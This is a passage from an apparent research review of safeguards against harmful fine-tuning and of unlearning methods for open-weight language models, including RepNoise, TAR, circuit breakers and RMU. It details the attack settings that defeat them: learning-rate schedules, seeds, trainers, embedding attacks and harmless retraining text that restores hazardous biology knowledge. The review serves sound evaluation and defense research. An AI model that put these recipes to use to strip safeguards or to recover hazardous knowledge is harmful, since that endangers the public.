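| The model keeps refusing after any small change to its weights or internal activations | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | Larger changes |
| Activations on harmful text carry no useful information | RepNoise | Activations that form during later training |
| The model still refuses, or breaks down, after a short simulated attack | Booster, TAR, CTRAP | Steps beyond the simulated ones |
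| Learning harmful answers damages general ability | SEAM, SDD | Weights at which that link no longer holds |

The defenses that simulate an attack show the problem most directly. If θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for the weights after the simulated attack, the developer minimizes

ordinary training loss at θ + λ × penalty at θ′

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Booster simulates a single step of fixed length ρ (rho) in the direction that lowers the loss on harmful answers fastest. The penalty is the amount by which that loss falls. For a short step, the fall is approximately ρ times the length of the gradient, so Booster trains the model to have a small gradient on harmful data at the released weights. But the penalty doesn't measure the gradient farther away.

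Suppose, for example, that the harmful loss falls by 0.01 per unit of distance within one unit of the released weights, and by 1 per unit beyond that. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent at first moves the weights by 0.001. The attack takes 1,000 steps to leave this flat region, during which the loss falls by 0.01. Ten more steps then lower it by a further 1. An evaluator who doubled the attack from 500 steps to 1,000 would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that it had converged. At a learning rate of 1, the attack would leave the flat region after 100 steps.

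*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to consider the attack's whole path. Some earlier defenses tried to slow harmful training by increasing the condition number, the ratio between the loss's sharpest and flattest curvature. This weakens the standard theory's guarantee of progress, but an attack can still progress quickly. Nguyen and colleagues instead derived a limit on how close an attack can get to its goal after a given number of steps. The limit protects the model only if the gradients stay small at every step, and they proved it only for losses with a simple bowl shape, which language models don't have. Their defense, BECON, also penalizes the improvement from one small step away from the released weights. This flattens the start of the path, but the theory requires the rest to be flat too.

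The flat-region account is only one possible explanation. Zloczower and colleagues say that it doesn't apply to every anchoring defense, and they measured harmfulness and ability rather than the shape of the loss. Their results are stronger evidence for the prediction that protection erodes than for any particular mechanism. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness when other parts of the attack change. Four defenses were fitted to the attack that their developers had trained against, and they often gave little protection when the data, the fine-tuning method or the starting weights changed.

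Training against a short attack can still help against a much longer one. The image classifiers with denoising layers were trained against 30-step attacks and kept an accuracy of 42.6% against 2,000-step attacks. This is probably because an attacker who alters images can't change any pixel by more than the limit, however long the attack runs, so the defender can train on the same region that the attacker has to stay in. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model has no such limit and can keep moving the weights away from the region that the defender prepared for.

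### What delay is worth

A defender might reply that slowing an attack is useful even if the attack eventually succeeds. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes strong resistance, which it suggests needs a theoretical argument, from weak resistance, which lasts for a limited number of steps. The paper says its own experiment was too short to establish even weak resistance and calls for much longer runs to find the step at which a defense breaks.

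Weak resistance can be enough when someone other than the attacker controls the training. Companies that fine-tune models for customers run the training themselves and can limit its length. If a defense reliably holds for 1,000 steps and the company never allows more than 500, customers can't train the model long enough to break the defense. Some of the defenses that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed were designed for such services, and a failure at 3,375 steps would not refute a claim that a defense holds for 500.

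With open weights, the attacker chooses the number of steps, so a defense that delays the attack helps only if the extra steps make it too expensive. That depends on how many steps the defense adds and how much each one costs. The known delays are often small. In most of the defended runs in *A Few Steps Further*, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training text as in the undefended model. Even TAR's fourfold delay in Rosati and colleagues' tests only raised the number of steps from 30 to 126.

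### Measuring delay

The number of steps alone is a poor measure of delay, because steps differ in size and content. Each step in Zloczower and colleagues' attack used eight examples of up to 512 tokens, or at most 4,096 tokens. Each step in O'Brien and colleagues' attack used up to 32,768 tokens, eight times as many. A defense that withstood 1,000 steps of the first attack might therefore have faced far less training than one that withstood 500 steps of the second.

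The content of the training text can matter even more than the number of steps. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model so that it no longer produced a particular secret, then trained it on the secret again. The secret came back within one to three steps, depending on which part of the model had been edited, but 50 steps of training on text without the secret brought back practically nothing. The unedited model needed two steps to reach the same threshold, so the edits delayed learning by at most one step, and one of them made it faster.

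Many evaluators test a model only before and after the attack, so they don't measure how many steps the attack needs to succeed. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) object in *TAMPERTEST* that this gives the same score to a model that stays safe for 400 steps and one that fails at step 50. They recommend testing the model throughout the attack and drawing a recovery curve, which shows how much of the unwanted behavior or knowledge has returned after a given number of steps.

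The area under this curve, divided by the length of the run, reduces it to one number: the average recovery during the attack. Suppose that two models both end up recovering 80% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. One recovers it during the first 100 steps, and the other recovers nothing until step 400 and then everything by step 500. With a test every 100 steps and straight lines between the results, the scores are:

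| Model | Recovery at the end | Average over 500 steps | Average over 1,000 steps | Average over 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails early | 80% | 72% | 76% | 79% |
| Fails late | 80% | 8% | 44% | 73% |

The two models look the same at the endpoint, but their averages over 500 steps clearly differ. In a shorter run, though, the average can make the model that fails late look strongly protected. An evaluator who stopped at step 400 would give it a perfect score. The average is therefore meaningful only together with the length of the attack, and readers need the curve to see whether it was still rising when the run ended.

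Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, used an area of this kind to compare unlearning methods. They defined recovery after *t* steps as

(*p*ₜ − *p*₀) / (*p*ᵣ − *p*₀)

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gives the forgotten answers after *t* steps, *p*₀ is that probability just after unlearning, and *p*ᵣ is the probability before unlearning. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. They fine-tuned each model for 64 steps on 40 of the 400 forgotten examples. A method called SimNPO regained 53% of the gap within 32 steps. Its average recovery over the run was between 0.31 and 0.35 across three seeds, and it fell to between 0.22 and 0.24 when they added their own technique, CLReg. They describe CLReg as slowing relearning rather than preventing it, and an attack of only 64 steps couldn't support a much stronger claim.

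The spacing of the tests affects this number. Tang and Khanna tested their models after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and gave each interval equal weight, so the first step counted as much as the last 32 combined. This emphasizes fast recovery, while weighting every step equally would emphasize late steps.

Dahlgren and Muhamed scored models by multiplying general ability by safety at each test, where safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model answers incorrectly. They attacked eleven models for 500 steps, and TAR came last with an average score of 0.145. Its general ability averaged only 0.144, while its safety averaged 0.917, which means that it answered only about 8% of the questions correctly. Guessing would get 25% right, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers to many questions. A curve of safety alone would have made this broken model look like the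 best protected one.

But their measure doesn't correct for where a model starts. Llama-3.1-8B, which has no special defense against tampering, scored 0.316, ahead of a defended Llama model at 0.297. A model can score well because it was capable and knew little about hazardous biology before the attack, even if the attack worked quickly. A more direct measure of delay is the number of steps a model takes to reach a fixed level of recovery, divided by the number a reference model takes. If the defended model never reaches that level, the evaluator can report only that it takes more steps than the attack ran for.

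The tests also have to start early enough to show when the reference model recovers. Dahlgren and Muhamed tested their models every 100 steps, but the undefended model in Rosati and colleagues' relearning tests passed 60% within 10 to 30 steps at all but the lowest learning rate. If the first test came at step 100, a defended model that took three times as long would appear to have failed at the same time as the undefended one.

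## Choosing the schedule, optimizer, random seed and training code

Two fine-tuning attacks with the same data, peak learning rate and number of steps can have very different results, because the outcome also depends on the learning rate schedule, the optimizer, the order of the training examples and the training code. Evaluators often take these settings from whatever code is available. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues varied several of these settings in attacks on RepNoise and TAR and broke both defenses, whose developers had reported strong resistance to fine-tuning.

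### How RepNoise works

A model trained to refuse harmful requests usually still has the abilities it would need to answer them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, which would explain why a little hostile training brings them back. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove the underlying information instead. Their method, RepNoise, works on the model's activations, which are the numbers that each layer passes to the next while the model processes text. It trains the model to minimize

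loss on harmless text + α × noise penalty − β × loss on harmful answers

where α and β set how much the second and third terms count. The first term preserves ordinary abilities. The last term has a minus sign, so training makes harmful answers less likely. The noise penalty measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, which would tell later layers nothing about the text.

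Most of RepNoise's protection comes from its noise penalty. Without it, attacks raised the harmfulness score to between 0.64 and 0.77 in all but the weakest case, apparently because defense training without the penalty changed mainly the last layers. The full method changes layers throughout the network, and freezing the earliest layers during defense training removed the protection.

Rosati and colleagues attacked a defended Llama-2 chat model with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, at learning rates of 3e-5, 6e-5 and 8e-5. The undefended model finished with harmfulness scores between 0.47 and 0.74, and the defended model finished between 0.08 and 0.13. They warned that an attacker who searched thoroughly over hyperparameters could still succeed.

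### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which has two stages. The first resembles RepNoise and trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text point in random directions, while preserving its predictions on other text. This stage alone lowered a Llama-3 model's WMDP-Bio accuracy to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6% on average.

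The second stage prepares the model for such attacks by simulating them. The program fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, measuring along the way how well the protection holds. It then restores the weights from before the attack and adjusts them to make the protection hold better next time. An exact adjustment would take too much computation, because it would have to trace the effect of each original weight through all 64 steps. The developers instead compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the original ones. They repeat this cycle 750 times.

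They first defined protection as a high loss for the attacker. The model learned to make that loss explode during the first few steps, but it stayed low at later steps. They switched to maximizing entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. With this goal, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high for all 64 steps.

The simulated attacks were quite similar to one another. For biology, all six used AdamW, a batch size of 64, a learning rate of 2e-5 or 4e-5, and no warmup.

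### Repeating the attack with different seeds

The RepNoise developers' code did not shuffle the training examples and always chose the most probable next token when the model answered questions, so every run gave the same result whatever the seed. Qi and colleagues used the released model with the same code and settings, but turned on shuffling and ran each attack with five seeds. The published scores fell within the range of their results. But at learning rates of 6e-5 and 8e-5, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

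They then repeated three of the TAR developers' own attacks five times each. Every attack ran for 1,000 steps on hazardous biology text at a learning rate of 2e-5:

| Batch size | Warmup | Originally reported WMDP-Bio accuracy | Highest of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | None | Near chance | Above 60% |
| 64 | None | About 45% | Above 60% |
| 64 | 30 steps | Near chance | Above 60% |

The same Llama-3 model scored about 71% before TAR, so the best runs recovered most of the difference. Here too, the original figures were within the range of the new ones, so TAR's developers had reported real results from an attack that sometimes fails.

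The first two attacks differ only in batch size. The attack with larger batches looks much stronger in the original figures, but the order of the examples could explain the whole difference. One run per setting is too few to compare settings when the outcome varies this much between seeds.

Unlike the RepNoise code, the TAR code was supposed to shuffle the data. Tamirisa and colleagues later traced the problem to a component of a widely used library. The component replaced the user's seed with a default one, so every order of examples in their test attacks had already occurred in the simulated attacks they trained against. An evaluator can catch this fault by comparing the loss curves of two runs with different seeds. If the curves are almost identical, the seed is probably not changing the order of the data.

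### What a given number of repeats can show

Suppose that each run of an attack has the same probability *p* of success, independently of the others. All *n* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack's probability of success on each seed, *p*, is 0.2, an evaluator who tries one seed will miss the attack 80% of the time. Trying five seeds reduces this to about 33%, and trying ten reduces it to about 11%.

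The same formula gives a limit on what a series of failures can establish. The largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which *n* failures in a row would happen 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The last column of this table gives the solution:

| Runs | Chance of at least one success if *p* = 0.2 | Chance if *p* = 0.05 | Largest plausible *p* after no successes |
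|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 49% | 14% | 63% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 14% |
| 60 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 5% |

After five failures, the attack might still work as often as 45% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten runs 99.7% of the time. Five failed runs are much better evidence than one, but the defense could still be one that almost any persistent attacker would break. These calculations apply to only one configuration of the attack, so repeating a badly configured attack sixty times reveals little about a better one.

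Averaging results over seeds hides the successes an attacker cares about. Suppose five attacks leave a model with WMDP-Bio scores of 25%, 26%, 27%, 28% and 64%. The mean is 34%, which looks like a modest recovery, but the attacker can delete the first four models and keep the fifth. The attacker can easily identify the fifth because WMDP-Bio is public and a failed run often shows in the training loss. The mean is a reasonable measure of accidental damage, because it describes what happens to someone who fine-tunes the model once and accepts the result.

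Reporting the highest score from several runs can reward luck, but the effect is small on a test as long as WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 questions. The scores of a model that guesses would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, and the best of five such models would score about 1.4 points above chance on average. Luck could therefore explain a rise from 25% to 27%, but not a rise from 25% to 60%.

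A defense that makes attacks unreliable increases the compute an attacker needs. If a run succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* runs on average to get one success, so a 20% success rate means the attack takes about five times as much compute. The developer can fairly claim this increase if the estimate of *p* is based on enough runs. The attacks on TAR took 1,000 steps on four processors, and five times that is still a small amount of compute.

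### Training code

Qi and colleagues next ran the attacks with the supervised fine-tuning trainer from Hugging Face, whose software libraries are standard in the field. Against RepNoise, the attacks succeeded more often and more consistently, and the defended model became as vulnerable as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also became more stable and usually recovered more accuracy.

The two programs also calculated the loss on different tokens. Training examples vary in length, so a program adds padding tokens to the shorter ones to make them equally long. The RepNoise developers' code calculated the loss on every token, including the question and the padding, while the replacement used only the answer. If a question has 60 tokens, the answer has 100, and padding brings the total to 512, only about 20% of the terms in the original loss come from the harmful answer.

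The researchers also changed how the RepNoise model generated its test answers, from always taking the most probable token to sampling at random, so the comparison doesn't isolate the trainer's effect. This matters less for judging a defense than for studying trainers, because the threat model lets the attacker use either trainer.

Another fault in the RepNoise code was that about 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. Qi and colleagues built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a test set of 699 questions, with no overlap between the two sets or with the defense's training data. The result was much the same, with no significant difference between the defended and undefended models after the attack. The overlap therefore doesn't explain why the defense failed.

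Such faults are hard to spot in a paper, which may list the learning rate and batch size but not which tokens count toward the loss. Other defaults can matter just as much. For example, many trainers clip gradients, shrinking any gradient above a certain size. A reader needs the code, or at least the names and versions of the libraries, to know what the attack did.

### Warmup and decay

The third of the TAR attacks in the earlier table raised the learning rate over 30 steps and then kept it constant. Qi and colleagues changed only this schedule, raising the rate over 100 steps and then lowering it along a cosine curve. The original attack gave widely varying results and sometimes failed. The new schedule consistently recovered most of the model's accuracy, and it worked even better with the Hugging Face trainer.

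The attack improved under the new schedule without needing more computation. The researchers estimate that both attacks took about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. If the cosine curve ended at zero, the new attack did less training in one sense, because its learning rates over all 1,000 steps add up to the equivalent of about 500 steps at the peak rate, compared with about 985 for the old schedule.

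Qi and colleagues changed the length of the warmup and the decay at the same time, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The loss curves suggest that the warmup was important, because the trouble began in the first few steps.

Which weights the attacker trained also mattered. Another of the TAR developers' attacks had the same settings as the second one in the table but used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. The developers reported that it largely broke the defense, and Qi and colleagues confirmed this. But the main table in the original paper gave a mean over 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA, so these failures barely affected the mean.

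### Why the original attacks on TAR failed

In the unsuccessful configurations, the gradients were extremely large during the first few steps and the attacker's loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights and broke the model. The remaining steps then trained a damaged model. With the new schedule, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly toward zero.

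Warmup limits this early damage by making the first updates small. If the peak learning rate is 2e-5, the first step uses a rate of 2e-5 with no warmup, about 7e-7 with a 30-step warmup, and about 2e-7 with a 100-step warmup. Summed over the first ten steps, the learning rate with a 30-step warmup is about 18% of the total without warmup, and with a 100-step warmup it is about 5.5%.

The optimizer can make an early explosion last longer. Leaving aside a few corrections, AdamW changes each weight by

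η × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

The division prevents a gradient that is 1,000 times larger from producing a step that is 1,000 times larger. But at the usual setting, an old gradient's share of the average in the denominator takes about 700 steps to halve. If a weight's gradient is 1,000 times its normal size at the first step and normal from then on, the weight's update at step 500 is still only about a fortieth of its normal size. An early explosion could therefore stall an attack as well as damage the model. Qi and colleagues did not test how much this effect contributed.

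The TAR developers' own results support the idea that the attacks broke the model. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when WMDP-Bio accuracy stayed low after an attack, the model's general ability was low too. In one 1,000-step attack, the loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of less than 0.1% for the correct next token. For about the first 200 steps, the model's predictions were almost random, with entropy close to the maximum.

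The developers regard this outcome as acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's job. A ruined model is indeed useless, but an attacker who sees the loss jump in the first few steps can stop, go back to the released weights and start again more gently. TAR's training simulated only attacks that began at the full learning rate, so the model withstood unstable attacks much better than stable ones.

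### Prompt templates and side effects

An evaluator can also underestimate what a model knows by asking questions in an unsuitable format. The standard WMDP-Bio test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. The first released TAR model for biology scored 24.0% in this format. When Qi and colleagues added the usual beginning-of-text token before each question, the model scored 39.8%.

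They also wrapped the questions in the chat format that Llama-3 was trained to expect. The model then tended to answer in full sentences, so comparing the letters' probabilities was no longer a fair measure. When people or another language model read the answers and extracted the chosen letter, accuracy was above 45%. These gains required no fine-tuning, which means the model had kept much of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to remove.

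The TAR developers independently traced the cause to a dataset meant to preserve ordinary abilities, which contained a lot of the biology material that the model was supposed to forget. They removed that material and trained a second version, which scored between 24.3% and 28.1% in all four formats that Qi and colleagues compared. The seed and schedule experiments used this corrected version, so the contamination can't explain those failures.

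The second version had serious side effects, however:

| Test | Original Llama-3 | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The model often produced nonsense, even in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied with more harmful requests than the original model, perhaps because the new training had weakened its earlier refusal training. MMLU scores alone would have shown a moderate loss of ability but not the collapse in mathematics. Since MMLU is a multiple-choice test, the model could score 55% on it without being able to write a coherent answer.

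### How the developers responded

Qi and colleagues discussed their implementations with both teams. The RepNoise developers had already listed higher learning rates, more data and unfamiliar data among the ways to defeat their method. An early version of their paper was titled "Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs", while a later version calls the method "a defence mechanism". The learning rate of 5e-6 that broke RepNoise in Rosati's 2026 tests was below the range in the original evaluation.

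Tamirisa and colleagues replied more directly in a later version of the TAR paper. They confirmed that robustness after 1,000 steps depends on the order of the data, and they now claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. In five repeats of one attack, the loss stayed high for 500 steps and then varied from run to run. They also reran 26 attacks on the corrected biology model, each for 500 steps with three seeds. The average WMDP-Bio accuracy afterward was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU.

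This is evidence that TAR is harder to attack than RMU under those conditions, but weaker evidence of how well TAR resists the best available attack. The figures for each attack are averages over three seeds, which could partly hide an occasional success. None of the 26 attacks used more than 30 steps of warmup, so none repeated the schedule that had worked most reliably for Qi and colleagues.

Rosati's 2026 tests are also relevant to the narrower claim, because they broke TAR well within 500 steps at every learning rate except the lowest. The training schedule had both warmup and decay, but the training data were WMDP-Bio questions, so the choice of data may have helped as much as the schedule.

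### The optimizer and starting text in an attack on circuit breakers

Similar problems affect attacks that don't change the weights. Circuit breakers are a defense that trains a model to redirect its activations on harmful text away from their original directions, so that it can't continue a harmful answer. Its developers tested it with an embedding attack. A language model first converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the attacker adjusts these numbers by gradient descent until the model starts to give the harmful answer. The numbers don't have to correspond to real words, and the attacker needs access to the model's internals.

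The original attack succeeded against a protected Llama-3 model on 9.6% of requests. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three changes to it:

| Attack | Success on Mistral | Success on Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with up to 20 responses checked | 100% | 100% |

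They replaced ordinary gradient descent with signed gradient descent, which, like PGD, uses only the sign of each gradient component. They left the learning rate unchanged, but the same rate produces steps of a different size under the new optimizer. If one component of the gradient is 0.001, ordinary gradient descent moves the corresponding number by 0.001 times the learning rate, while signed gradient descent moves it by the full learning rate, 1,000 times as far.

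Schwinn and Geisler also changed the attack's starting point. The original attack began from a row of the letter "x", and the model would produce the opening words the attacker wanted and then continue with more x's. Schwinn and Geisler began instead from a few sentences asking the model to follow instructions. They made the two changes together, so their figures don't show how much each helped. They did no further tuning.

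For the last change, the researchers generated a response after every five steps of the attack, 20 for each request, and counted the attack as successful if any response was harmful. The responses came from successive stages of one attack, so they were not independent, and the formula for repeated runs applies only loosely. The same reasoning still holds, because an attacker can read all 20 responses and keep the best.

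Checking more responses also gives the automated judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless responses would flag at least one in a set of 20 harmless responses about 33% of the time. Schwinn and Geisler therefore read a sample of the responses. They found one false success among 20 and three false failures among another 20. Several other responses to the request with the false success were harmful. They concluded that the judge had probably not exaggerated the success rate.

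The same attack succeeded on every request against three models without circuit breakers. Its success therefore shows that the defense doesn't stop an attacker who can set the embeddings freely, but not how well the defense works against ordinary written prompts. Schwinn and Geisler consider this kind of access unrealistic for models a company keeps private and relevant mainly to models with public weights.

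## Choosing the attacker's data

A fine-tuning attack can use a good learning rate, enough steps and several seeds and still give misleading results because of the text it trains on. For example, Rosati and colleagues' attacks may have taught the models some of the biology in WMDP-Bio. Training on text without that biology avoids this problem, but if such an attack fails, an attacker with more suitable text might still succeed.

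### From the removed text to unrelated text

Developers of unlearning methods usually work with two collections of text. The *forget set* holds the material that the model should lose, and the *retain set* holds material that it should keep. Attackers can draw on either one or on other sources. This table lists the options in order of closeness to the removed knowledge:

| Attack data | Example | If the knowledge returns | If the attack fails |
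|---|---|---|---|
| The removed text itself | The forget set or the test questions | The model may simply have learned the material again | Strong evidence of resistance, if the settings were good |
| Other facts from the same field | One part of the forget set, with the test on the rest | The knowledge was still in the weights, if the two parts are independent | Fairly good evidence of removal, if the settings were good |
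| Related but harmless text | General biology articles | The knowledge was still in the weights, and an attacker needs no hazardous text to get it back | Weak evidence, since closer data might work |
| Unrelated text | Wikipedia articles, everyday instructions | The knowledge was still in the weights, and ordinary users could bring it back by accident | Very weak evidence |

If a model recovers the knowledge after training on the removed text, it may have learned the material anew or still had it. To tell which, the evaluator has to compare how fast it learns with how fast a model that never knew the material does. The other kinds of data don't contain the answers to the test, so if the model recovers after training on them, the answers must have come from its weights, which means the developer hid the knowledge without erasing it.

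### Testing on facts the attacker never saw

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that distinguishes recovering knowledge from teaching it anew. Under their strict definition, removal is complete when the mutual information *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) is zero, where *Y* is the correct answer to a question and *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning. Someone who examined the weights could then predict the answer no better than someone who hadn't. For example, the World Health Organization began in 1948, but if it had begun in 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should look no different.

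Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so the researchers estimate it with an attack:

1. They collect multiple-choice questions whose answers don't help with one another, and divide them into five groups of 157.
2. They unlearn all five groups, using plain statements of the facts instead of the questions.
3. They retrain the unlearned model on the questions and answers in four of the groups, 628 in total.
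4. They test it on the fifth group, which the retraining left out.
5. They retrain and test the original model in the same way, and divide the unlearned model's accuracy by the original's to get a recovery rate.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. RMU disturbs the model's activations on the unwanted material, gradient difference raises the loss on that material while lowering it on the retained material, and the third method trains the model on wrong answers. The researchers adjusted the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5%.

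For the retraining, the researchers tried six learning rates between 1e-7 and 3.2e-6, each double the one before. They used Lion, an optimizer that takes steps of equal size for every weight, so these rates aren't comparable with those for AdamW. Each run lasted six epochs, and they tested the model after each epoch and kept the best result. They repeated this with a second held-out group, averaged the two results and reported the learning rate with the highest accuracy on the held-out questions. They ran the same search against every unlearning method. An attacker who didn't know the held-out answers couldn't choose the best run this way and would need some luck to match these results.

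The recovery rate was above 88% for all three methods on facts the model learned during its original training. These included dates of twentieth-century events, academic subjects, and a version of WMDP from which the researchers had removed overlapping questions. In the academic test, the attack worked even though the four retraining groups and the held-out group covered different subjects. The 88% figure somewhat exaggerates the recovery because it isn't adjusted for guessing. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned model scored 53% after retraining, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 80% of the original's lead over the 25% expected from guessing.

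The test only works if the facts are independent, so Deeb and Roger checked their independence using randomly generated names and birth years. A model that had never seen these birth years scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining on the others. Guessing would score 25%, and luck could explain the difference, since 31.2% was the best result from a small test.

They also checked that the attack can recover knowledge that is certainly still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, which left the first half unchanged. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

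The ordinary birthday experiment, in which the researchers first fine-tuned the whole model on the birthdays because no model could already know them, gave different results from the other datasets. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for the other two methods stayed below 35%, close to chance. Facts from a recent fine-tuning may be easier to erase than facts from the original training. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts that the model has to learn first, so they may overstate how well a method would work on real hazardous knowledge.

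Small faults in the attack data can change whether an unlearning method appears to work. An earlier version of the birthday data led to the opposite conclusion. It listed a few names more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information after unlearning with every method. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers removed them, and the recovery largely disappeared for two of the methods.

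A failed attack of this kind doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger expect it to miss knowledge if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because uncovering some facts wouldn't help uncover the rest. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which researchers can't easily divide into independent pieces.

### A method that nearly passes

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with new unlearning methods. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions from WMDP. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, and retraining on four-fifths of the facts brought the score on the rest back to 54.6%. With the most resistant new combination of methods, retraining raised the score only from 25.9% to 31.6%. That combination left the model's general knowledge almost intact.

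The new methods rely on an observation about activations. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions, which many texts share, and only a little along the rest. Older unlearning methods mostly change the shared directions, and these are also the ones that an attack restores first. In a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of the change that an attack reverses after *T* steps:

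recovery ≈ 1 − e^(−*c*σ²*T*)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along a given direction and *c* is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to restore, so the new methods concentrate their changes in low-variance directions.

By itself, this formula implies that the attack is only delayed and would eventually succeed if run for much longer. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the attack's gradients along these directions largely cancel out across examples, which would prevent reliable recovery even in a long run. Their derivation assumes that the attacker's text varies along the same main directions as the forget set, so an attacker might do better with different text.

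### Recovery from harmless text

Two other studies from 2024 tested whether attackers need any hazardous text. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B. One was trained with RMU. Another was trained with negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes the forgotten answers less likely than they were in the original model. The third was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), an ordinary form of safety training that teaches the model to prefer a refusal to an answer. The researchers fine-tuned each version with LoRA on 5 to 1,000 examples from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia.

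The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio. The defended versions scored as follows:

| Method | Before the attack | After 5 forget-set examples | After 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Ten harmless examples restored about as much of the hazardous knowledge as five hazardous examples did, and they lowered general-knowledge scores by less than two percentage points. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three versions recovered fully. Ten examples are too few to teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must have still been in the model.

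The ten examples that Łucki and colleagues describe as unrelated came from a collection on general biology, so "related but harmless" is more accurate. The Wikipedia articles were the least related data they used.

The figures are less useful for comparing the three methods, because all the runs used the same learning rate, 2e-4, which may have suited NPO badly and lowered its scores. More data also meant a longer attack. Each run made three passes through the data, one example at a time, so ten examples meant 30 steps and 1,000 meant 3,000.

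Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless text based on public articles. They chose 15 WMDP questions, looked up articles on their general subjects and had GPT-4 write background paragraphs from them. A second pass removed any text that contained an answer. The fine-tuned models then answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the answer choices, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. One model's average score rose from 1.27 to 6.2.

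The grades don't distinguish recovered knowledge from recovered fluency. In the example Hu and colleagues print, the unlearned model wrote near-gibberish, so fine-tuning on almost any clear prose might have raised its grade.

A cleaner experiment by the same researchers used TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. They trained a model on the whole collection and then made it unlearn ten of the authors. Next, they retrained it on text that named one book by each author and asked it for the others. The model recovered titles in 40% of cases after 30 steps but only 20% after 60, apparently because it had started to overfit the retraining text. A model trained only on the retraining text recovered none, so that text alone could not have supplied the titles.

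Hu and colleagues also varied the closeness of the text directly. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", unlearned the lists and tested whether the pair came back:

| Retraining text | Pair recovered |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No retraining | 0% |

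Closer text worked much better here. The strength of the original association mattered too. Seventeen steps of retraining recovered the pair every time when it had appeared seven times in the lists, but never when it had appeared only once.

### Topic and sentence form

In 2025 the same group released BLUR, a benchmark that sorts retraining texts by how relevant their topic is to the forgotten material. More relevant text led to more recovery. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, reran these comparisons and found a flaw in the design. The model trained on each text once, so longer texts gave it more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single test at the end could miss the peak.

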